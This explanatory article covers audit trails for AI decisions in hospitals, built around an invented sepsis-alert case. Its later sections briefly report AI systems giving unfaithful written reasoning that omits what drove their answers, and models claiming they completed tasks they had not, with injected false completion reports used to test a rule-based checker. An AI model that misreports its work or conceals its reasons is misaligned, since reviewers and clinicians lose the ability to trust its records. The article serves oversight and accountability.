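# Audit trails for AI decisions: reproducibility, retention and learning from failures

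## What an audit trail for an AI decision is

An audit trail for AI decisions is a lasting record of what an automated system received, which model and rules it applied, what it produced, and what people then did. Hospitals and banks need such records because someone may have to examine a decision months or years later, when engineers have replaced the model and nobody remembers the case. The idea is older than AI. NIST's *audit trail* entry, in the US standards agency's glossary, requires a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events "from inception to results". Clinical researchers use a similar definition, which ACRP's *Audit Trail* entry takes from the international guideline for clinical trials. It covers both automated and manual actions, and calls for a record of who acted, when and, where applicable, why.

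An audit record is the structured entry for one decision, containing its inputs, versions, output and the human response. An audit trail is the ordered collection of those records, together with the record of changes to models and policies. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses mainly on the changes. Its trail links each training run, deployment or rollback to the people who approved it and the conditions they set. It covers single outputs in less detail, as summaries that point to fuller logs elsewhere. A hospital that has to answer for one patient's care needs both the decision records and the record of changes.

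### An invented case

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to estimate each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. At 03:12 the model scores one patient 0.57. Under the rules in force that night, policy version 7, the system alerts the ward at 0.60 or above, so it sends nothing. Five hours later the patient deteriorates.

Version 7, then two weeks old, had raised the threshold from 0.55 to reduce false alarms. The same score would have set off an alert under the old threshold. Staff had also drawn a blood lactate sample at 02:10 (lactate often rises in severe sepsis), but nobody filed the result until 03:40, 28 minutes after the model ran.

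The model need not have malfunctioned. A decision like this depends on a chain of components: the feed that carries laboratory results, the model, the threshold, and the screen that displays the alert. A failure in any of them looks the same from the bedside, because no alert arrives. Replay, which means running the decision again from its preserved inputs and versions, can show whether the lactate would have raised the score past 0.60.

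### The model and the policy

The model computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*) from the patient's data *x*, and the policy turns that score into an action by comparing it with a threshold *τ*. The policy alerts if *s* ≥ *τ* and otherwise does nothing. At 03:12, *s* was 0.57 and *τ* was 0.60, so the policy did not alert. A policy version is the exact set of rules and thresholds in force at the time of that comparison. It often includes more than a threshold, since a hospital may also mute repeat alerts or wait for several high scores in a row.

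Hospitals do change the policy without changing the model. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial product in Epic's electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system for patient data, orders and notes. Its second version scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each health system picks its own alert threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the model at three Massachusetts hospitals while it ran in "silent" mode. It computed scores that no clinical team saw, so the policy was to do nothing with them. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

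Changing the policy alone can change which patients get an alert. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* compared two rules applied to the hourly output of one model. The simple rule raised a warning whenever the probability crossed 0.5. The stricter rule raised an alert only after a set number of warnings within a time window. Moving to the stricter rule, without retraining the model, cut the false-alarm ratio from 21.39% to 3.18% and the share of sepsis patients caught from 93.05% to 88.19%. Version 7 in the invented hospital is the same kind of trade, which can be reasonable and still leave a particular patient without an alert.

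Muting alerts can do more damage than its designers expect. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, the system's ability to identify patients who would develop sepsis fell to about chance. They suspect that early false alarms suppressed later, useful alerts.

A hospital can also replace the model and keep nearly everything else the same. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed four US health systems that replaced the first version of Epic's model with the second. The clinical workflow stayed the same except for which model triggered the alerts, and the old model kept scoring patients in the background.

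It also helps to keep the score and the rule separate in software. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, describes a text classifier that answers yes, no or "to be determined". Its thresholds are recorded as policy, outside the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so an operator can make the system more cautious without retraining it, and a reviewer can recover the score and the rule separately. Different people should also own the score and the rule. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* argues that the right threshold depends partly on intensive-care beds and staff, and a model's developer knows little about those.

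Although the model and the policy are separate, a threshold has a meaning only for a particular model on particular patients. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had each tuned the model on their own past patients, and the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system whose developers had fixed the alert threshold at 0.72 in a configuration file. When they checked, only 621 of 160,748 time windows had reached it, and the system had caught 12.9% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated. They now derive the threshold from each fitted model (it came out at 0.153) and store it with that model. If the invented hospital's vendor updated the sepsis model, the 0.60 threshold could become stricter or looser even though version 7 of the policy had not changed. An audit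 record therefore has to identify both the model version and the policy version.

"Policy" can also mean a document, and this ambiguity causes trouble in practice. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance design for company AI systems, notes that AI policies often begin as documents. It requires firms to turn them into rules that software enforces, and to log the rule's identifier and version with each result. Committee minutes that approve a threshold of 0.60 are evidence of what the committee intended, but they do not establish what the software did in a particular case.

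### Four records that people mistake for an audit trail

A technical system log records software activity, such as requests, errors, sign-ins and response times. NIST's *audit log* entry describes a chronological record of system activities but does not require that anyone be able to reconstruct a decision from it. For 03:12, such a log might show that the scoring service ran without error, which would do little to explain the decision. *Brain API* (2026), which presents a control system for AI agents, includes a small test of whether six questions an auditor might ask afterwards can be answered from the record alone. The system's own decision record answered all six, while a conventional log of admissions and rejections answered two. The log could not show what alternatives existed, which of several options the system had picked, or whether anyone could reproduce the decision. The system's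 developers designed both the record and the questions, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The log's score is more informative, because they gave the log credit for the error messages it really produces.

Hospitals already keep audit trails, but these mostly record who opened which chart in the electronic health record (EHR). *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces rows from Epic's logs, each with a worker's ID, a patient's ID, an action such as opening the medications tab, and a time. ISO's draft international standard for these trails, *Health informatics* (2026), allows links to clinical content but not the content itself, and its scope excludes detecting application flaws and reconstructing data. Those limits are sensible for a tool meant to catch snooping, but they leave a fully compliant hospital with no record of why an alert did not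 fire. *Updating ePHI Definitions* (2025), a white paper from the engineering standards body IEEE, calls for new definitions that include AI activity. The terminology is also unsettled. TechTarget, a trade publication, uses "audit trail" only for the activity log and calls the fuller record a "decision trail".

A model's documentation describes the model in general. It is usually a model card, a short document on intended uses, test results, limitations and known risks. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) distinguishes model cards, which cover design, from a separate runtime record, which has to cover what a service actually ran for a given request. The distinction matters because many AI services now choose among model versions, tools and fallbacks for each request, under the same product name. In the sepsis case, the model card would be the same before and after version 7. Developers'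 own tracking tools record data and code versions in more detail than a model card, but Ojewale and colleagues point out that these tools often omit who approved a change and why.

An explanation of a model's output gives the reasons for the score, often by ranking the inputs that raised or lowered it. For the 0.57 score, it might rank heart rate first. That ranking could be correct and still omit the raised threshold, which isn't part of the model, and the late lactate, which never reached the model. The FUTURE-AI guideline for health care, developed by 117 experts from 50 countries, lists traceability and explainability as separate principles, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes that people often confuse the two. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* highlights the guideline's practice of logging both AI predictions and clinical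 decisions.

Systems that write out their reasoning add to the confusion because the text looks like a record of what happened inside them. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* warns that reasoning traces do not by themselves demonstrate faithful interpretation, and it asks for a stable model version with every output. People can also read too much into an audit trail, which Ojewale and colleagues concede establishes the order of events but not whether one caused another.

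A patient's medical record is the account of their care. The National Learning Consortium's *Legal Health Record Policy Template* (2013), a US model policy for hospitals, defines the official version as the declared record of the services a provider delivered to a patient, which the hospital releases on an authorized request. *Designated Record Set*, a brief from AHIMA, the American association of health records managers, excludes administrative, derived and aggregate data from that version. A risk score computed from other entries looks a lot like derived data, and a threshold setting looks like administrative data, so a hospital could follow this wording and keep neither in the chart.

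Timing is the subtler problem. By morning, the chart contains a lactate sample from 02:10 and perhaps a score from 03:12, so a reader would assume that the model had used the lactate. But the lactate result was not filed until 03:40, and that time may exist only as metadata, which casual users of an EHR do not see, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. An audit record prevents this mistake by including an input snapshot, which is the data the system actually had when it made the decision.

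### Three uses, with different demands

People use an audit trail to review a single decision, to hold individuals and firms to account, and to learn from many decisions. A trail built for one of these purposes can work poorly for the others.

To review the 03:12 score, a clinician needs the values that reached the model, the fact that lactate was missing, the threshold, and what the ward staff saw on their screens. A summary is not enough, because a single missing field may explain the score.

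Accountability involves a different set of people. Someone proposed version 7 and someone approved it, both presumably with evidence about false alarms, and the vendor may or may not have known that laboratory results arrive late. A family or a regulator can ask about any of this years later and has no reason to take the hospital's word, so the record has to be permanent and tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical health system that uses an AI assistant to draft visit notes. Its safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups on abnormal results, and reviewers need to know which version was active, which settings it used and who approved its wider rollout. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many real deployments those details are scattered across vendor documents, EHR settings and email threads.

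Learning from many decisions requires records that keep the same fields, with the same meanings, month after month. EHR logs began as a security tool, and *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* argues for using them in research and quality improvement. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, had already tested whether the logs could show how primary care physicians open and respond to alerts in their inboxes. In the sepsis case, one missed patient cannot settle whether the new threshold was a mistake, but a comparison with every other patient who scored between 0.55 and 0.60 since version 7 took effect might. That comparison is possible only if the hospital kept records of the scores that led to no alert, and a model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, nearly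 all of them uneventful.

That volume creates a conflict between the uses. Ojewale and colleagues advise organizations to minimize personal content in their logs and to prefer metadata over raw text. This suits large-scale comparison and protects patients, but the reviewer of the 03:12 decision wants the raw values.

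## What the record of one decision must contain

A computer can log almost anything, so the designer of an audit record mostly has to decide what to leave out. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a removal test. An item belongs if removing it from an otherwise complete record would leave a later reader unable to do something the record exists for, and should be left out otherwise.

Brandes says a record should let a reader do four things: explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, derive it again (or see exactly why that is impossible) and challenge it. He draws ten questions from these uses. Most are obvious, such as who decided, on what material and under which rule. Designers more easily forget to ask what the outcome does *not* establish. In the invented sepsis case, the system raised no alert at 03:12 because a score had fallen below a threshold, but a tired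 doctor could easily have mistaken its silence for a finding that the patient had no sepsis.

### The fields, group by group

The record needs identifiers so that a reviewer can tell which of a patient's 96 daily scores is in dispute and connect it to the nurse, the alert and the later transfer. It also needs separate fields for when staff drew the sample, when somebody filed the result and when the model ran, because a result can be late, as the lactate was.

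The input snapshot must include each value, its unit, the feed it came from and its arrival time. It must also mark which values were missing. If lactate does not appear, nobody may have ordered the test, the result may have been late, or the feed may have broken, and each problem needs a different fix.

The model version identifies the software that produced the score, but settings outside the model can also change the score. Many clinical models cannot run with missing data, so the software fills in a typical value. A reviewer who doesn't know that the software assumed a normal lactate will misread the score of 0.57. For a language model, the settings include the full prompt and the parameters that control how randomly it picks words.

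The record must contain the policy's version and the result of every rule the software checked, including rules that did not fire. If version 7 also muted repeat alerts, the ward would receive no alert whether the score was below the threshold or the alert was muted.

The record should include the raw output as well as the action, because a score of 0.57 against a threshold of 0.60 raises questions that a score of 0.12 would not. The case for recording uncertainty is less clear. A confidence figure that no rule used and nobody saw doesn't help explain the individual decision, although it may help a hospital that studies thousands of decisions.

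Whether the record must include rejected alternatives depends on the system. A threshold rule has only two possible actions, and the score and threshold already show why it did not raise an alert. A system that chooses among five nursing homes must record the ones it rejected, because a reviewer cannot otherwise learn whether it considered the suitable one.

The record should include the exact message shown to the clinician and where it appeared. An entry such as "Alert sent" is not enough, because the alert may have gone to a tab that nobody opens at night, or it may have said "elevated risk" without the score.

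If someone overrides the model's output, the record must show who did it, when and why, along with the original output and what replaced it. The record must also include the action that followed and a link to the outcome. Nobody knows the outcome when the model runs, so the hospital has to add it later as a linked entry, without changing the original.

Here is the record for 03:12, with invented values.

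| Group | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and time | Decision, patient and admission numbers; model ran at 03:12:07 | Which of the night's scores is this? |
| Input snapshot | Heart rate 112, filed 03:02; temperature 38.3 °C, filed 02:48; lactate pending, sample time 02:10 | Did the model have the lactate? |
| Model and settings | Sepsis model 2.4; software fills a missing lactate with the hospital median | What did the model assume in its place? |
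| Policy and rules | Version 7; alert at 0.60 or above: not met; mute rule: inactive | Why did no alert go out? |
| Output and uncertainty | 0.57; the model gives no range | How close was it? |
| Alternatives | No separate field | None |
| Display | No alert; score not visible on the ward screen | Could anyone on the ward have acted on it? |
| Override | None; the ward had nothing to reject | Did a person suppress the alert? |
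| Action and outcome | No action; added later: link to the deterioration that morning | What happened to the patient? |

The most useful entry here is probably the pending lactate, and a system that logs only the values it received would not have it.

### A record built around one proposed action

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed clinical designs, developed at Duke University. The software sits between a language model and the hospital's systems. The model proposes an action, such as sending a patient's referral papers to a nursing facility. A separate rule-based checker, called the sentinel, then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, or blocks it and calls in a person. Each attempt gets its own decision record.

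Their worked example begins at 14:02:11, with an order to discharge a patient to a skilled nursing facility. The system freezes the patient's data 34 seconds later and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The record then lists the evidence consulted, including a local procedure that requires a screening form before any referral. It also lists two policies, each with its version and result. The medication policy passed, and the placement policy (version 2.1) failed because the form was missing.

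Two facilities appear as rejected options. Nobody had verified that the one nearest the family could provide the care, and the other was outside the patient's insurance network. The sentinel returned a verdict of "revise", so the system drafted a task to obtain the form and left the case manager's sign-off as "pending". The whole process took 59 seconds.

This is a good record of why a referral did not go out, and it covers most of the groups above. The system computes the hash before the model proposes anything, so the sentinel checks a plan against what was known at that moment.

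But the example has gaps. It refers to a model card but doesn't give the version of the language model that drafted the proposal, even though the accompanying ledger entry identifies the exact build of the sentinel. It has no field for what the case manager saw. The snapshot stores pointers to data instead of the data itself. One pointer is a search for the patient's most recent creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, and the same search a day later may return a different result. The hash would reveal the mismatch but could not recover the old value. In the sepsis case, a pointer to the "most recent lactate" would by morning return the result that the model never had.

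Wu and colleagues report that they have run the decision record and its ledger only on retrospective hospital data and synthetic patients. They have specified the connection that would write actions into a commercial EHR but have not built it, and they have computed the outcome measures only on retrospective examples. In their bench tests, no proposal reached approval, partly because the data lacked screening forms and insurance records. The fields for a completed action and its result therefore remain the least tested part of the design. A trial across Duke's inpatient discharge units is planned.

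They also injected five types of fault into proposals, such as an invented policy number or a step falsely reported as complete. The sentinel caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals built from synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 built from real records. However, the team derived the faults from the sentinel's rules, and they acknowledge that they need a test set from another source.

### How much to record when nothing happens

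ClinGuard handles actions that a hospital takes one at a time. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) starts from high-speed automated decisions such as fraud checks, where the overhead of a full record matters more. It also starts from the problem that no single record joins the evidence about a decision. The software that runs a model logs the score, the rules engine logs the rule, monitoring tools log the traffic between systems, and the governance documents are stored elsewhere.

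His Decision Event Schema covers four layers in one entry: the model's output, the evaluation of rules, the links between systems, and governance information such as human overrides. Its fields fall into six groups, for inputs, logic, system boundaries, quality, overrides and time. Solozobov found no other source that proposed the boundary group as a separate requirement. For each connection between systems, this group records the expected delay, the expected data format and what should happen if the other system fails. In the sepsis case, it could show that the hospital had designed the model to carry on without a laboratory result.

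Ten fields are compulsory. They include an identifier, a timestamp, the output, whether anyone overrode it, and which of three evidence tiers applies:

| Tier | Estimated size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | The compulsory fields |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | Adds inputs, shortened logic and risk level |
| Full | 5–20 KB | All six groups |

The lightweight tier is for every decision, and the larger tiers are for those that cross a risk threshold or look abnormal. This works badly for the sepsis case. The 03:12 score crossed no threshold, so it would get the lightweight record, which has no inputs, model version or policy version. A reviewer would learn only that the system did not alert, which was already known. However, Solozobov advises using at least the sampled tier for all decisions by systems classed as high-risk under European law, and a hospital should follow that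 advice.

It could probably go further and keep a full record of every decision. A hospital with 500 inpatients and a score every 15 minutes makes 48,000 decisions a day. At 20 KB each, full records would take up just under one gigabyte a day. Solozobov estimates that the slowest method he considered for protecting records against tampering could process at least three full records a second, so even if the model scored all 500 patients at once, the records would be finished in under three minutes. He extrapolated these speeds from other systems and did not measure them, but three minutes is well short of the 15 between scores. Most clinical models make too few decisions to need the tiers.

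Two other features need changing for clinical use. By default, the schema stores personal input values as hashes, so a reviewer can confirm a suspected lactate value but not read an unknown one. For a machine-learning model, the schema records the inputs, the outputs and the system's authority, but not the model's internal logic. Solozobov says an explanation of that logic has to come from elsewhere.

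### Tests that designers write for their own records

*Brain API* defines seven things that a decision record should contain. In the prototype's printed example, three are complete, three are partial, and the snapshot of conditions at the time of the decision is absent. That record still answered all six audit questions, while an ordinary admission log answered two. The comparison seems weaker given that none of the questions concerns what the system knew, which a clinician reviewing the 03:12 score would ask first.

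The reproducibility question was also easier than it sounds. The test checked whether the chosen option was the highest-ranked of those the record listed as having passed the policy check, and it was in all 10 decisions. This shows that the record is internally consistent, but not whether the same policies, run again on the original inputs, would pass and fail the same options.

The comparison does show that a log that receives one proposal and one verdict cannot list alternatives, whoever writes the questions. But the score of 6 to 2 does not measure how much better the record would serve a reviewer. The project's results with outside material were more informative. The prototype at first disagreed with 5 of the 42 correct verdicts supplied with a public library of policies, which exposed a fault in its rule language that inspection had missed. After the repair, it agreed with all 42.

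Brandes has the same difficulty, since he wrote the record format, the sample records and the checks. He made 164 copies of three records and put one defect in each copy. Ordinary schema validation, which checks that a record has the required structure, rejected the 51 copies that lacked a compulsory section and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of challenge were blank.

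He then turned to a format that other people had designed, the European Union's public database of reasons that online platforms give for restricting content. From a record in that format, a reader could answer four of his ten questions fully, two partly and four not at all. Of 25 real statements he drew from the database, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. That count is approximate, because a language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades. Hospitals that make "reason for override" compulsory may well get text that likewise doesn't explain the decision.

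A more convincing test would have people outside the project write the questions, ideally from old incident reports and before they see the record.

### What the law and the standards leave open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It prescribes no format and, for most systems, no list of fields that a hospital could adopt. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation. The requirement will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

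The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists what these logs must contain: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list includes input data only for matches. A sepsis log built the same way would record the alerts but not the 03:12 score.

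People also read requirements into Article 12 that are not there. Solozobov lists tamper-resistant recording as one, but Help Net Security notes that the article does not use the word "tamper-proof". The Help Net Security writer argues that logs would have no value as evidence if someone could alter them undetected. That is a sensible reason to protect logs, though he is also building a tool that signs them.

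Two standards are meant to supply the detail, and ISO/IEC 24970 is the international one. According to VDE, its 2025 draft calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The information to log is mostly about errors: codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft requires no fixed structure, but an annex offers a sample. These fields would help an engineer diagnose a crashed scoring service, but they would not explain the missing alert at 03:12, because nothing crashed and the error fields would correctly be empty.

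The other standard, prEN 18229-1, is European and would connect that technical work to the Act. It covers how a manufacturer uses risk management to identify the events worth logging, so two manufacturers of similar sepsis models could reasonably choose different events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that standards of this type can give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, meaning that a regulator starts by assuming that a product that follows the standard meets the law.

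Neither standard is confirmed as published. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard, was open for voting until February 10, 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* also lists it as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, now gives the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international text has been published or soon will be, but the page still labels the European version a final draft. The European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is further behind. It is a draft from May that went to national members for comment, and the Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives July 27 as the end of that stage. The same entry describes the standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely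 to settle what a clinical record should contain.

### What hospitals can already express in FHIR

Many health systems exchange data in a standard format called FHIR, which has two types of entry that suit an audit record. An AuditEvent records who or what acted, when, on which data, and whether the action succeeded. A Provenance entry records where a piece of data came from. If the hospital stores the 0.57 score as a FHIR entry, a Provenance entry can record the model that produced it, the exact versions of the heart rate and temperature that the model used, and the policy in force.

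A Provenance entry has to describe another entry. If the hospital stores only the scores that set off alerts, it has no entry from 03:12 for Provenance to describe. Neither building block has a dedicated place for what appeared on the nurse's screen.

Developers have extended both for AI. Solozobov describes a 2023 extension of AuditEvent that adds the model's identifier and version, the output with its confidence score, and fields that link each entry to the one before. The fields he lists do not include a threshold or a policy version, so the extension would have recorded 0.57 but not the change that mattered. HL7, the organization that maintains FHIR, has also been drafting *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to labeling data that an AI system produced and using Provenance to identify the system. That would help a doctor who finds a machine-written diagnosis in the chart, but a full decision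 record needs more than these labels.

### When a language model writes out its reasons

Some clinical systems now produce a paragraph of reasoning with each recommendation. It is safer to treat that text as another output than as the reason for the recommendation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. A clinical model could likewise pick up the words "rule out sepsis" from a clinician's note and then cite only the vital signs.

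A model's written reasoning may well come before its answer and still be wrong about what caused that answer. It would then pass the test Brandes borrows from American administrative law, which treats reasons supplied after a decision as suspect because people rationalize.

A hospital should still keep the model's written reasoning whenever a clinician read it before agreeing with it. One governance system that Solozobov describes deliberately leaves an AI agent's reasoning out of its records to keep them reproducible, which would go too far in these cases. The text passes the removal test because reviewers need it to establish what persuaded the clinician, though they can't use it to establish why the model produced its recommendation.

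To answer that question, the record needs what reached the model, such as the full prompt, the documents it retrieved, and the tools it called with their results. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared the main standards and regulations that apply to AI in drug development. They found that many mention audit trails or event logs, but few define how to reconstruct what an agent did between the request and the answer. They give the example of a system that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. Each component does its job correctly, but one handoff omits the sites' current capacity, so the ranking is misleading and the final text would give no sign of the omission.

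A model can write that it has sent a referral when it hasn't. Wu and colleagues therefore treat generated text only as an explanation. In their design, proof that a task is complete requires a recorded change, such as the facility's acknowledgment.

### When a clinician sees the output and does nothing

Suppose the score had been 0.62 and the alert had gone to a nurse, but no order followed. The nurse may have disagreed with the alert. She may have agreed but been called to another bed, or phoned a doctor who decided to wait. Or the alert may have appeared on a screen that nobody was looking at.

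The Decision Event Schema requires every record to state whether an override occurred, but it requires a name and a reason only if one did. A record of "no override" therefore looks the same whether a reviewer considered the decision and agreed, a reviewer considered it and disagreed but nobody recorded the disagreement, or no reviewer was present.

The record should contain what software can observe and leave the interpretation to people. It can show that the alert reached the workstation at 03:12, that a particular user opened it at 03:14 and closed it four seconds later, and that nobody ordered a test or treatment in the next hour. It should not describe the alert as "ignored", since that is a conclusion about what the user was thinking. Even "opened" does not prove that the user read it. The 2023 clinical extension that Solozobov describes logs cases in which a radiologist ignores a finding,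 so that an organization can tell model failures from clinicians' lapses, but four seconds of screen time is poor evidence that a radiologist ignored something.

A hospital can also design the workflow so that a lack of response triggers a recorded event. In the nursing-facility pathway of Wu and colleagues, a referral is escalated to a case manager if the facility has not acknowledged it within four hours. Similarly, a sepsis alert that gets no response within 15 minutes could pass to the charge nurse, and the record would show who took it up. This would add interruptions on a ward that may already have too many. Forcing the first nurse to type a reason before closing the alert would be worse, because the record would fill with whatever is quickest to type.

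### The choices that people made earlier

At 03:12 the system compared 0.57 with 0.60. Brandes would say that an ordinary event log is enough for that step, because the system mechanically applied an agreed rule. The decision that took judgment came two weeks earlier, when people at the hospital raised the threshold.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, makes roughly this argument for reviewability. As Brandes summarizes it, they divide an automated decision into stages that include commissioning, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards, and work out what an organization should record at each. For the sepsis model, the record would include why the hospital bought it, whose patients the developer tested it on, what figures on false alarms supported version 7, and what the hospital did about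 earlier misses. A reviewer with only the machine's record would find that every step at 03:12 worked as designed and might stop there, without examining whether the people responsible for the design had made reasonable choices.

The obvious objection to fuller records is that they cost more and fewer people read them. The removal test doesn't resolve this objection because it ignores cost, and a field passes even if it is needed for only one question in ten thousand. Cobbe, Lee and Singh require records to be proportionate and comprehensible but leave the format to others.

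Part of the objection is weaker than it looks. Storage is cheap at a hospital's volumes. The reasons for version 7 need to be written down only once, because each of the 48,000 daily records can include a policy number that points to them. People also don't have to read a full record to use it. Wu and colleagues pair the long decision record with a compact ledger entry and have drafted a short incident report that links to both.

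The time people must spend is harder to avoid. Wu and colleagues note that someone must own each rule and threshold, review it regularly and decide when to retire it, and that their software cannot supply the staff. Record-keeping can also change the behavior it is meant to record. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about records kept for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organization called it positive, but some described colleagues who falsified records, adjusted their timing or content, or put events into flattering categories.

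The fields that a person has to fill in take the most work and are also the easiest to fill in badly. A hospital should automatically collect whatever its software already has, which covers nearly everything in the table above, and ask its staff for very little. The reason for an override is worth asking for, because no software can supply it and the clinician may not remember it a month later.

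## Reproducing a past decision

A hospital that claims it can reproduce the 03:12 decision could mean any of four things, some much harder to do than others.

| Claim | What it needs | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| A reader can follow the record | Entries that make sense on their own, and a way to notice missing ones | What the system received and did, provided the record is genuine |
| The policy step gives the same action again | The recorded score, the policy version and anything else the rules looked up | The rules in force lead from that score to that action |
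| The model gives the same output again | The exact input, model version and settings, and usually the same software and hardware | That model, given that input, produces that output |
| The model gives an output within a stated tolerance | The exact input and model version, and a tolerance chosen beforehand | The recorded output is close to what the model normally produces |

If an audit trail has no entry for 03:27, when the next score was due, the model may not have run, or the logging software may have lost the entry. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) asks for records that let a reader tell a missing entry from a moment when nothing happened. Each entry has to make sense alone and carry identifiers for related entries, so that a reader knows which ones are absent. Tallam tested the idea by reconstructing 1,000 synthetic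 workflows from incomplete records. The reconstructions never omitted an action that had happened, although the method allows them to include some that had not. A log that holds only alerts can't meet this standard, because a period without alerts looks the same as a logging failure.

None of the four claims establishes that the decision was right. If version 7's threshold was a mistake, a replay will repeat it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a language model server that returns zeros to every request, which would be perfectly repeatable but useless. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) cites a study of financial AI agents that found no detectable correlation, over thousands of runs, between the repeatability of the agents' decisions and their accuracy. Reviewers still need replay, because without it they may spend weeks analyzing a decision that the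 system never made.

### The policy step is the easy part

A decision of this kind has two steps, and one line can describe both:

action = P_v(M_w(x), c)

Here *x* is the input snapshot. M_w is version *w* of the model together with its settings, such as the hospital median that replaces a missing lactate value, so M_w(x) is the score. P_v is version *v* of the policy. The context *c* is everything else the rules use, such as the time of the patient's last alert.

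At 03:12 the score was 0.57, and P_7(0.57, *c*) is "no alert". Anyone who has the rule can check that by hand without the model, which the vendor may have retired by then. Because the rule is deterministic, the same version with the same score and context must return the same action.

Tests support this. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a script used the log of an AI agent's control system to re-derive the decision behind each of 7,500 actions. All 7,500 decisions matched the originals, but the actions were all harmless and allowed, so the test did not cover refusals. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) describes the same exercise for a single decision. The procedure reloaded the stored raw output and policy, and every recomputed value matched the original. A working deterministic rule should give perfect scores, so these results mainly confirm that the logs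 had kept everything the rules used.

If a replay of a deterministic rule gives a different action, something is missing from the record. For example, if the model returned a score of 0.597 and the log rounded it to 0.60, the replay sends an alert where the live system did not.

The context is easier to get wrong. Suppose the policy muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, and another patient scored 0.65 at 03:12, five hours after an earlier alert. The system correctly sent nothing. A reviewer replays the decision at noon, using code that reads the current time from the computer's clock. Nearly 14 hours have now passed since the earlier alert, so the mute has expired and the replay sends an alert. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds an AI agent's state from its log. In that system, code that will be replayed must take times and random numbers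 from recorded values. Nothing enforces this rule when the code first runs, but a strict replay later detects the violation and identifies the first event that differs.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts whatever a decision depends on into things software can recompute, things it can save a copy of, and things nobody captured. This is a useful way to check a design before anything goes wrong. The threshold comparison belongs in the first group and the time of the last alert in the second. A replay can't cover anything in the third group, so a hospital should know what is in it before promising anyone a reproducible decision.

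Policy replay takes few resources, so it is also useful before an incident. Wu and colleagues require it whenever someone changes a rule in their discharge system. The new version must run against stored transactions, and reviewers check what it newly allows and what it newly blocks.

### When a fact was true and when the system knew it

Replaying the model is harder, first because its original inputs can be difficult to recover. Suppose the hospital in the example kept the 0.57 score but no input snapshot. A month later, a reviewer queries the hospital database for the patient's results up to 03:12 and runs the same version of the model on them. The query returns the lactate result, which the model didn't have originally, because the database stores it under its draw time, 02:10. The model now scores the patient 0.68, and version 7 of the policy triggers an alert.

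The model used the hospital median because nobody had filed the lactate result yet. Without knowing this, the reviewer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the live system had malfunctioned or that somebody had suppressed an alert.

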